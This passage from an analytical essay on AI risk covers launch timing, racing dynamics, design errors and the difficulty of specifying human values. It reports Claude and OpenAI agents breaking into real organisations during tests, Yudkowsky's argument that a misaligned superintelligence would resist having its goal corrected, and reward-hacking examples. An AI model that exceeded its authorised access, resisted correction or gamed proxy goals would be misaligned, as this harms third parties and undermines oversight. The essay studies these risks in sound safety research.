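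When readers raised the same objection online, Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers learn something by working out what each part implies. He added that governments already act more as if they care about their living citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever exist. Others answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

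Even a little concern for the future makes a longer wait acceptable. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, they could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 16% instead of 32%.

A second objection is that the models measure how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Many people want their grandchildren to grow up, or want the world to continue after they die. Bostrom argues that concerns for relatives might roughly cancel out, because the wish to protect children favours waiting and the wish to save ageing parents favours speed. That reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000,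 and he considers it paternalistic to tell them they are mistaken about their own preferences.

Häggström adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient chooses the operation for himself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, including those who would refuse. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree. This objection holds even if all of Bostrom's numbers are right, because a gamble can be good for people on average even when nobody has the right to make it for them.

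Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his formula could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. In the first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk above which a launch no longer raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also thought that allowing technology to advance might differ morally from killing people by lottery, even if the numbers were the same. His answer is reasonable, but it means that a rise in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

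Readers also objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome. A badly aligned AI, or one that served a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in terrible conditions. If failure were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk in the first model would fall from 97% to just under 49%. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence also might not kill everyone, which would raise the break-even risk.

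Some asked why the choice should be between superintelligence and death when medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would make waiting less harmful. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. But he models this as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He told readers that longevity research had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

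Häggström suspects that these qualifications would let Bostrom retreat to the modest claim that he was only exploring one moral view, while readers remember a bolder claim about moving fast. When a commenter raised a similar worry, Bostrom agreed that people might well quote him that way.

### When someone else might launch first

All of these calculations assume a single decision-maker who can choose the date, but several companies and countries are working on advanced AI. Conitzer uses game theory to study what two players should do when each can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. A player who starts it receives a benefit of 1, which the other does not share. Each process also causes an expected damage of *r* to both players.

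Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. The table shows the results when *r* is 3/4, with player A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1/4 if it starts, and the same goes for B. So both start and both lose 1/2, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players gain even if both start. Above 1, starting does a player more harm than good, so each should hold back whatever the other does.

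The risks might not add up at all. Perhaps any such process would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. A second process then creates no further danger. With *r* at 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

A should hold back if B does. But if B is going to start anyway, A faces the full danger whatever it does, so it should start too and get the benefit. This is a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player should cooperate only if the other does, and it arises for any *r* above 1. When *r* is below 1, both players start, and both are better off than if neither had.

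Conitzer compares the second game to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, a single candle will burn the whole house down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but each might if they expected the other to. He thinks they could end up doing this out of habit, if they had always lit tiny, harmless candles and the shops then began to sell only large ones. Similarly, AI developers may be used to everyone pressing ahead and expect the same with recursive self-improvement.

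Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process added half as much danger as the first, the players would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* was between 2/3 and 1, and in a Stag Hunt when it was between 1 and 2. Above 2, each player should hold back whatever the other does.

An agreement to wait needs different terms depending on whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to start if it trusts the other to hold back, so the agreement mainly has to give both sides that assurance. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. A developer with a clear lead could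 instead use some of it for safety work without anyone else's agreement, but Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months.

The two sides may disagree about *r*, because weighing the damage against the benefit depends on moral views as well as technical ones. A developer who counts only people now alive, and expects them to gain centuries of life, may put *r* at 1/4 and start regardless of what anyone else does. A rival who counts every future generation may put *r* far above 1 for the same system, but no assurance from that rival would give the first developer a reason to wait.

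## How human design error bears on caution

A developer who thinks it is safe to start recursive self-improvement is assuming, among other things, that its engineers gave the system the goal they intended. They may instead have made a design error, which is a mistake in choosing a system's goal or in building the system to pursue it. Such an error can occur without the malice involved in misuse or the bad luck of a part wearing out.

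### Kinds of design error

An *implementation slip* is a gap between the design and the code. The mother who pays her son to play the piano might mean to pay him by the hour but accidentally set the app to pay by the minute. Someone who compares the settings with her intentions can find the mistake.

Yudkowsky uses the term *philosophical failure* for cases in which designers give an AI exactly the goal they intended, but the goal is a bad one. Similarly, a mother might succeed in having her son learn the piano when he would have been happier playing football. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who tells an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system the programmer admires. The first communists were mostly idealists who expected people to work less and live better, and he stresses that people who cause a huge catastrophe need not be evil or unusually stupid. An AI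 could correct its makers' mistakes about astronomy by looking at the evidence. But if they make communism itself its goal, rather than the better lives they expect communism to bring, evidence that communism makes people poor gives the AI no reason to stop.

In a *technical failure*, the code runs as written but doesn't do what its designers think it does. The mother sets the rate correctly and is right to want her son to learn, but she wrongly thinks that recorded hours mean practice.

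Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with an old story about the US Army, though he could find no first-hand report of it. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had kept back as a test, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Checking the code would not have revealed the problem, because the code contained no mistake, and the test missed it because the test photographs had the same flaw.

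### Minsky's warning

Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, wrote about such mistakes in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*. He expected people to stop writing detailed programs and instead tell computers what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, which is close to how people now use AI coding agents. He warned that people often don't know what they want, though they like to think they know and just can't express it. He also warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may not realise until too late that the servant misunderstood the goal.

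Minsky thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-seeking programs that made themselves more and more powerful. With such machines, he wrote, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples all come from fiction, such as the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* that protect people from themselves. He offers this as a warning and doesn't explain how a small mistake would lead to such a large result.

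His point about methods does show a drawback of Yudkowsky's advice to program ends instead of means. Yudkowsky notes that a chess program limited to moves its programmers could choose would play no better than they do, so they have to let it search for good moves. But the designers of a more general system can't check in advance every method such a search might find.

### Yudkowsky and Hibbard on smiling faces

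Yudkowsky's main example of a technical failure is a proposal that Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published in 2001. Hibbard wanted superintelligent machines to love all humans unconditionally. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what those machines had learned as the basic values of far more intelligent ones, with human happiness as the reward.

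Yudkowsky asked what such a machine would classify as a smile. If the category it learned included tiny pictures of smiling faces, a superintelligence could score far higher by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces than by making people happy.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He said that the army's primitive network had little to do with his own proposal, which used reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards. He also found the example contradictory because it supposes an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

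Yudkowsky (2006) answered in a public email that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had learned from the same photographs. The mistake looks stupid only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. The AI consists of its code, rather than receiving the code as instructions it can reject if they seem wrong.

The later essay *Magical Categories* develops the point. Telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding whether both count as smiles is a different task. Suppose the training examples are three smiles labelled "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled "no". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels perfectly, but so does a rule that also accepts microscopic smiley faces, so the examples give no reason to prefer the rule the designers want.

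A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of examples fits a vast number of these rules, and how the system generalises determines which one it learns.

Hibbard was right that an AI could tell a smiley from a face, as today's models easily can. But a system can recognize the difference and still have a goal that doesn't depend on it, just as the fourteen-year-old knows that playing a recording isn't practice. Hibbard's plan also took its standard of happiness from the simpler machines, so the standard would not automatically improve as the AI became cleverer.

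Yudkowsky's argument has a gap too. Many rules fit the training examples, but that doesn't mean a real system would learn a disastrous one. The rule a neural network learns isn't random, and networks often generalise as their designers hope. Yudkowsky shows that good results in training can't guarantee a safe goal, but not that the goal will probably be unsafe.

Better recognition wouldn't solve the whole problem. A machine that counted only real human smiles could still force people's faces into a permanent smile. By 2004 Hibbard had proposed that the system should keep updating its definition of happiness based on whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a superintelligence might then mass-produce something that only resembled people agreeing.

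Hibbard later partly accepted his critic's view. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful ends. Hibbard still wanted AI to learn human values from data, because he thought people could not describe them adequately with rules. But he also thought it would be difficult to prove that a system was ethical, and suggested that designers estimate the probability of failure and minimize it. The dispute remains a standard example, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells it as a fable about a real problem.

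### How often experts make such errors

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that any number of AI researchers had made similar mistakes. He had quoted Hibbard because Hibbard's mistake appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. He also called his own *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) "a legitimate example of what not to do". One ideal he described there was an AI that would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant.

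*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an implementation slip at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that people rated highly, but a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The model therefore learned to write whatever people rated lowest. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only when training had finished.

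More recent evidence comes from benchmarks, the sets of problems that researchers use to measure AI. Whoever writes a benchmark has to specify in advance what counts as a correct answer, which is a small version of specifying a goal. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that professional developers had screened for unfair tests. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

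FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, had similar trouble. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

These errors did little damage, and the organisations responsible published them. People might also take more care over a superintelligence than over a test. But a programming problem is far easier to specify than a goal that has to reflect the complexity of human values. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified were also looking for exactly this kind of flaw.

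Mistakes in setting up tests have also harmed outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The staff's mistakes in setting up the tests and the models' skill at breaking into computers were enough to cause this, without anyone at Anthropic giving a model a malicious goal.

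Experts can also be slow to believe that their own projects are dangerous. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and declined to judge its claims about superintelligence, but agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that money, the hope of glory and ordinary optimism lead people to play down risks. It added that companies find it hard to stop after spending billions. The book's examples include the Titanic, where people had trouble believing in the disaster even as the ship took on water.

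### The argument from no second attempt

Most design errors do little lasting harm because people notice and fix them. Engineers learned to build safe bridges and aircraft partly by studying the ones that failed. The argument for caution is that this method works only if people survive the failure and can try again, and a self-improving AI with the wrong goal might prevent both.

Yudkowsky thinks programmers can change an AI's code without its consent while they are cleverer than it is, but that nobody could do so once it is superintelligent. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist the change, which would stop it from achieving that goal, and a system cleverer than people would probably succeed. Its designers would therefore need to get the goal nearly right before it became superintelligent, without having practised on a superintelligent system.

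If a safe design has to meet 1,000 independent requirements, and engineers have a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting them all right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, they would need a 99.999% chance on each requirement. At 99.9%, the design would contain one error on average. That would be excellent for ordinary software, where engineers could find and fix the error, but terrible if a single error were fatal.

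Design errors tend to cluster, because a team that misunderstands one requirement will probably misunderstand related ones. The result of the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. With the same 99.9% chance of meeting each requirement, the chance of meeting all 1,000 could be anything from zero, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 99.9%, if all errors always occurred together. Clustering makes a flawless design more likely than it would be if errors were independent, but it also makes errors harder to catch, because reviewers may share the misunderstanding that caused them.

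The calculation also assumes that every requirement is essential. If only ten of the thousand were, the chance of meeting all ten would be 99%. Nobody knows how many requirements are essential or how reliably engineers would meet them, so the 37% figure illustrates how small error rates add up but does not measure how likely a real project is to fail.

### Whether faulty software would just fail to work

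In many programmers' experience, a mistake usually makes a program crash or do nothing useful. Many serious errors in a self-improving AI would probably likewise keep it from becoming capable enough to do harm.

The errors that remain in finished software are those that didn't stop it from working well enough to be released. A security flaw can remain in a popular program for years because the program still does its job. Developers of a self-improving AI would likewise soon notice an error that stopped it from improving, but they could easily miss one that let it keep improving while pursuing the wrong goal.

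OpenAI's reversed sign shows how this can happen. Ziegler and colleagues say that reversing the reward would usually have produced nonsense, as the comforting view predicts. But the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to natural language. Together, the two reversals produced fluent text of the kind the reward was meant to discourage most.

A team skilled enough to build an AI that improves itself could still make an elementary mistake about its goal, because the team gets different feedback on the two tasks. If an attempt at self-improvement fails, test scores show it quickly. Tests can reveal a mistake in the goal only if their designers thought to look for it, and the tank researchers did not think to check for the effect of the weather.

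### Whether gradual deployment gives enough attempts

If AI improves in small steps, each new system will reveal some mistakes, and developers will have many chances to learn from them before any system is strong enough to take control. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, for example, did real harm but left the company able to correct its methods. The economist Robin Hanson similarly thought, in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

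This is the most serious objection, because it denies that there would be only one attempt. It is strongest if lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones, and if people act on them in time. Nobody knows exactly when mistakes would become irreversible, so developers can't know how many attempts they have left.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn enough even from an obvious disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, they say they wouldn't be surprised if humanity responded minimally or in a way that backfired, and they compare this with the response to COVID. Companies have reacted to some accidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But a two-week pause doesn't show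 that a company would give up a system worth billions.

Gradual progress also exposes people to danger for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models irreversible loss of control as a hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't already. At a constant 1% a month, the total probability is about 11% after a year and passes 50% in less than six years. Slower development takes more months to reach the same abilities, so it reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls enough to offset the extra time.

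Safety research could reduce the monthly risk. If that risk started at 1% and fell by a twentieth of its current level every month, the total probability would never exceed about 18%, however long development continued. But in the model the risk also rises as AI becomes more capable, so research has to reduce it faster than growing capability increases it. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the monthly risk.

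### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn the case for caution on its head. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so anyone who gave it to her would be replacing a few broken bones with a possible death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

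1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not provide safety measures. They treat it as a puzzle, since apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and ask readers which premise they reject. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't go on to become more dangerous. They count a failure as serious if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

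An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, such as regulators, programmers and whoever has to cut the power. They also compare near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without aiming. These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but the example of a monthly hazard that shrinks by a twentieth shows that lasting risk need not make failure certain. The first premise requires the risk to stay high enough for long enough, which Cappelen and colleagues make plausible but don't prove.

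Others would reject the second premise, because safety measures can limit the damage as well as delay it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that it is easy to make a ripple in a pond and very hard to undo one. They also concede that some measures do both. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so helping her to climb higher might be a good idea after all.

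The size of the first failure may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. They agree that someone who can save only the village obviously should, even though the first successful attack would then be the much larger one on the town. They say AI is less clear-cut because none of the later disasters is certain. The destruction of the village might even lead the town to protect itself.

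That answer weakens their case, because it assumes that the town's safety measures would do some good. The climber also differs from AI developers in that her fall ends the climb, whereas they may fix the immediate fault after a small disaster and continue towards the same dangerous level of capability. The early failure then helps only if it persuades them to stop or teaches them to proceed more safely. Cappelen and colleagues say that their reasoning would apply again to each new climb, but that doesn't explain why a series of small failures would prevent a fatal one.

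In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader admitted that their own proposed alignment methods were vulnerable to the criticism. Another objected that people such as Yudkowsky want a halt to development as the main safety measure, which in the climber comparison would mean helping the climber down. The third premise is false for a halt, because a halt doesn't raise the power at which AI first fails. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

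The argument has more force against measures that mainly encourage developers to build the next, stronger system. A test that finds no fault might do this, especially if its designers made an unnoticed mistake. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI which merely seems safe could attract more funding and so bring the final disaster closer.

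## Why human values are hard to write down as a goal

Even designers who made no mistakes in their code would have to describe what they want, and people leave most of what they want unsaid. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He didn't mention that he also wanted to eat and hug his family, because he didn't think of either. Francis Heylighen, who retells the legend in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, says people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, so they can't list them for a programmer.

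One modern example is judging scientists by how many papers they publish. The institutions that do this want good science, but Heylighen argues that they encourage researchers to publish partial and repetitive results. Adding more measures helps only up to a point, because someone then has to decide how much each one counts. A person buying a kettle may care about both its safety and how sustainably it was made, but probably can't say whether safety matters three times as much or one and a half times as much.

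### How much one missing value could matter

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. That experience could contain love, beauty and discovery, but Yudkowsky thinks a future spent repeating it would be worth almost nothing.

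Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it is making great discoveries without making any. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He also says that many omissions would do less damage, and that he would welcome a future full of beings whose lives he couldn't understand. But he thinks even such a future would come about only if something that valued it worked towards it.

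Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine need not get bored. It has to explore to avoid missing better options, but only enough to find a good one, which it can then repeat forever. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as a quirk of evolution. In the online discussion *What is human morals and metamorals?*, he rated the probability that an evolved alien species would share this kind of boredom as "medium", and the probability that a self-improving machine that wanted only paperclips would share it as "low". One reader complained that he had given no arguments for these ratings.

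Another reader agreed that a system relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe, but pointed out that the system would first need a lasting and overwhelming advantage over everything else. If many systems with different goals had to compete, an omission from one system's goal might not determine the whole future.

Human values also change without AI. Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat such change among human descendants as minor or unimportant. If every change in values were fatal, people would have to fear their own descendants as well as machines. Yudkowsky can reply that those descendants would probably keep the human tendency to get bored, but nobody has a list of the values whose loss would be fatal. Yudkowsky's essay relies on thought experiments, though others have since built mathematical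 models of the idea.

### Moral theories as goals

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *The singularity and machine ethics* that human values are too complex for a designer to capture easily by borrowing a theory from philosophers, who have spent more than two thousand years trying to reduce what matters to a few principles. They imagine a genie that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, forever. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody expects, and it follows its instructions literally, without common sense. They think a superintelligence would be similar, and ask what it might do with some simple goals.

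| Goal | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that replay one extremely pleasant experience |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires as fully as possible | Rewire people's brains so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground |

The machine rewires people because their desires conflict with one another and with other people's, and changing the desires is easier than satisfying them. A more scientific definition of the goal wouldn't necessarily help. If designers defined pleasure by the brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant, the machine could produce that activity in people who were doing nothing.

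Muehlhauser and Helm list more than a dozen other moral theories, including Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, but leave readers to test most of them. They don't claim to have shown that every moral theory would fail. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* is more hopeful about the need for precision, arguing that it helps people choose an ethical system.

### Four ways to give a system a goal

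Developers can give a system *explicit rules*, but rules conflict and contain vague words. A rule against harming people doesn't settle whether an AI should help someone buy junk food or find an abortion clinic. Rules also omit whatever their author failed to foresee, including ways around the rules themselves. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes a machine that grants wishes by controlling which future comes about. The user asks it to get their mother further from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Yudkowsky then adds a button for the user to press if the result is bad, and tells the machine to avoid futures in which anyone presses it. A burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button.

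A *numerical reward* can cover every situation, but only by reducing everything that matters to one number. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 10 for each vase it breaks. To maximize its score, it should break a vase whenever that lets it deliver eleven more parcels, and it has no reason to avoid hitting a cat, which doesn't affect the score. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A single total can be high even when one of those variables is far outside its limits.

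*Learning from human ratings* avoids having to state values in advance, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have described. Usually, a person picks the better of two answers, and developers train a model to predict such choices and use its predictions as a reward. The choice doesn't record the person's reasons or anything they failed to notice. People must also choose between options they may be unable to compare. Someone torn between two careers might pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that such forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone.

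Asking raters to explain their ratings may not recover what the ratings leave out. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Few noticed the swap, and the rest readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected.

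Developers can also write a *document of principles* that describes in ordinary language how a model should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, such a document can use a word like "honest" without defining it. But developers can't foresee every case, and the model may fill the gaps differently than they would have. They also still have to train the model to follow the document, and if they use ratings to do so, the problems with ratings return.

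### Why choices don't reveal goals by themselves

Since people struggle to say what they want, some researchers try to have AI infer it from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this can't work without assumptions about how people make mistakes. It describes a person as a goal combined with a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into choices, including all the person's biases, but an observer sees only the choices.

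Suppose Tom always eats salad at lunch and crisps late at night. The table shows three explanations that fit his choices perfectly.

| What Tom wants | Salad at lunch | Crisps at night |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Good choice | Mistake |
| To be unhealthy | Mistake | Good choice |
| Salad at lunch and crisps at night | Good choice | Good choice |

Suppose Tom eats salad at lunch and crisps at night. He may want to be healthy and make a mistake at night, perhaps because he is tired, or he may want to be unhealthy and make a mistake at lunch. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for another ten years wouldn't show which is right. An AI that thought he wanted to be healthy would hide the crisps, while one that thought the opposite would hide the salad.

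The same trick works for anyone. Call the goal *R* and the planner *p*, and let −*p* be the planner that treats every goal as *p* would treat its opposite. Then:

*(−p)(−R) = p(R)*

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help identify what a person wants. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation that Tom wants exactly what he eats is probably shorter than the true one, because it doesn't have to account for his mistakes. A realistic explanation would have to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate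 more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable explanation would be this complex, but they don't prove it.

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, that they can't learn from observation alone. Assuming that people choose better when rested would rule out the idea that Tom wants to be unhealthy. But it wouldn't settle whether his crisps are a mistake or a pleasure he is entitled to, which an AI shopping for him would need to know.

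An AI could ask Tom what he prefers. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two sets of preferences that would leave exactly the same record but call for different actions. Any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, however long the record is. A reliable statement from the person can show which set is theirs. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

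An observer may also not know what a person believes. Someone carrying an umbrella on a sunny day may hate getting wet or may have misread the forecast. By the formula in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with ten situations and two options in each has 211 unknowns, covering preferences, beliefs and patience, but people's choices supply only 10 numbers from which to estimate them. Researchers have to make assumptions to fill the gap, such as that people's beliefs are correct.

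In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what people want when they are still learning how to get it. They prove that some methods can work under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### Whose values to specify

Even a perfect account of what each person wants wouldn't settle what an AI should do when people disagree. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C from best to worst, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan the AI picks, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

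Muehlhauser and Helm think Arrow's theorem is a severe problem only if preferences are mere rankings. An AI with information about how strongly each person felt could give more weight to those who cared more. However, it would need a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge is difficult.

Muehlhauser and Helm favour giving an AI the values people would have if they knew more and had thought harder. Yudkowsky's version of this idea, *coherent extrapolated volition*, relies on people's wishes agreeing to some extent once they have reflected together. Two people who disagree because one has a fact wrong might well come to agree. But Muehlhauser and Helm accept that nobody knows how far everyone's values would converge, or which procedure would be right. A reader of *Value is Fragile* doubted that he would accept a weighted sum of all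 such human moralities, and thought the resulting future might horrify him.

For now, the companies that write principles for their AI systems decide which disputes to settle themselves and which to leave to users. Leaving a dispute to users works less well when what one user wants would hurt somebody else.

### What language models already understand

Much of this argument dates from a time when computers could barely understand an ordinary sentence. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He concluded that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. His case is stronger now that models are much more capable. Heylighen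 likewise thinks that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and that the real challenge is making sure they apply those values intelligently.

In Barnett's summary of their reply, the MIRI researchers say they never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty is making it care about them. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes compares this to people's attitude to evolution. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but knowing this gives them no reason to object to contraception.

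Barnett accepts this distinction, but says MIRI's researchers expected both tasks to be hard. He points to a 2017 talk in which Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares called it a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Barnett is right that today's models are unlikely to make such a crude mistake, so the literal-minded genie of Muehlhauser and Helm is a poor description of how these models interpret a request.

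Barnett suggests that developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the goal of another system. He thinks the model would only need to judge about as well as an average person. That may be true in familiar situations, where people can check the answers against their own judgement. But the model's approval would still be a proxy for a good outcome, and a much more capable system might find outcomes that the model approved of by mistake.

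## Why a goal that is safe in a weak system can fail in a strong one

An AI's goal can fail as the system gets stronger, just as the mother's rule about piano practice failed only once her son was old enough to exploit it. A weak system mostly reaches ordinary outcomes, where the proxy it optimizes roughly matches the intended goal. A stronger system can find the rare outcomes that score highest because the proxy overvalues them.

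### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains that Marilyn Strathern later generalised his point into the familiar form of *Goodhart's law*: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

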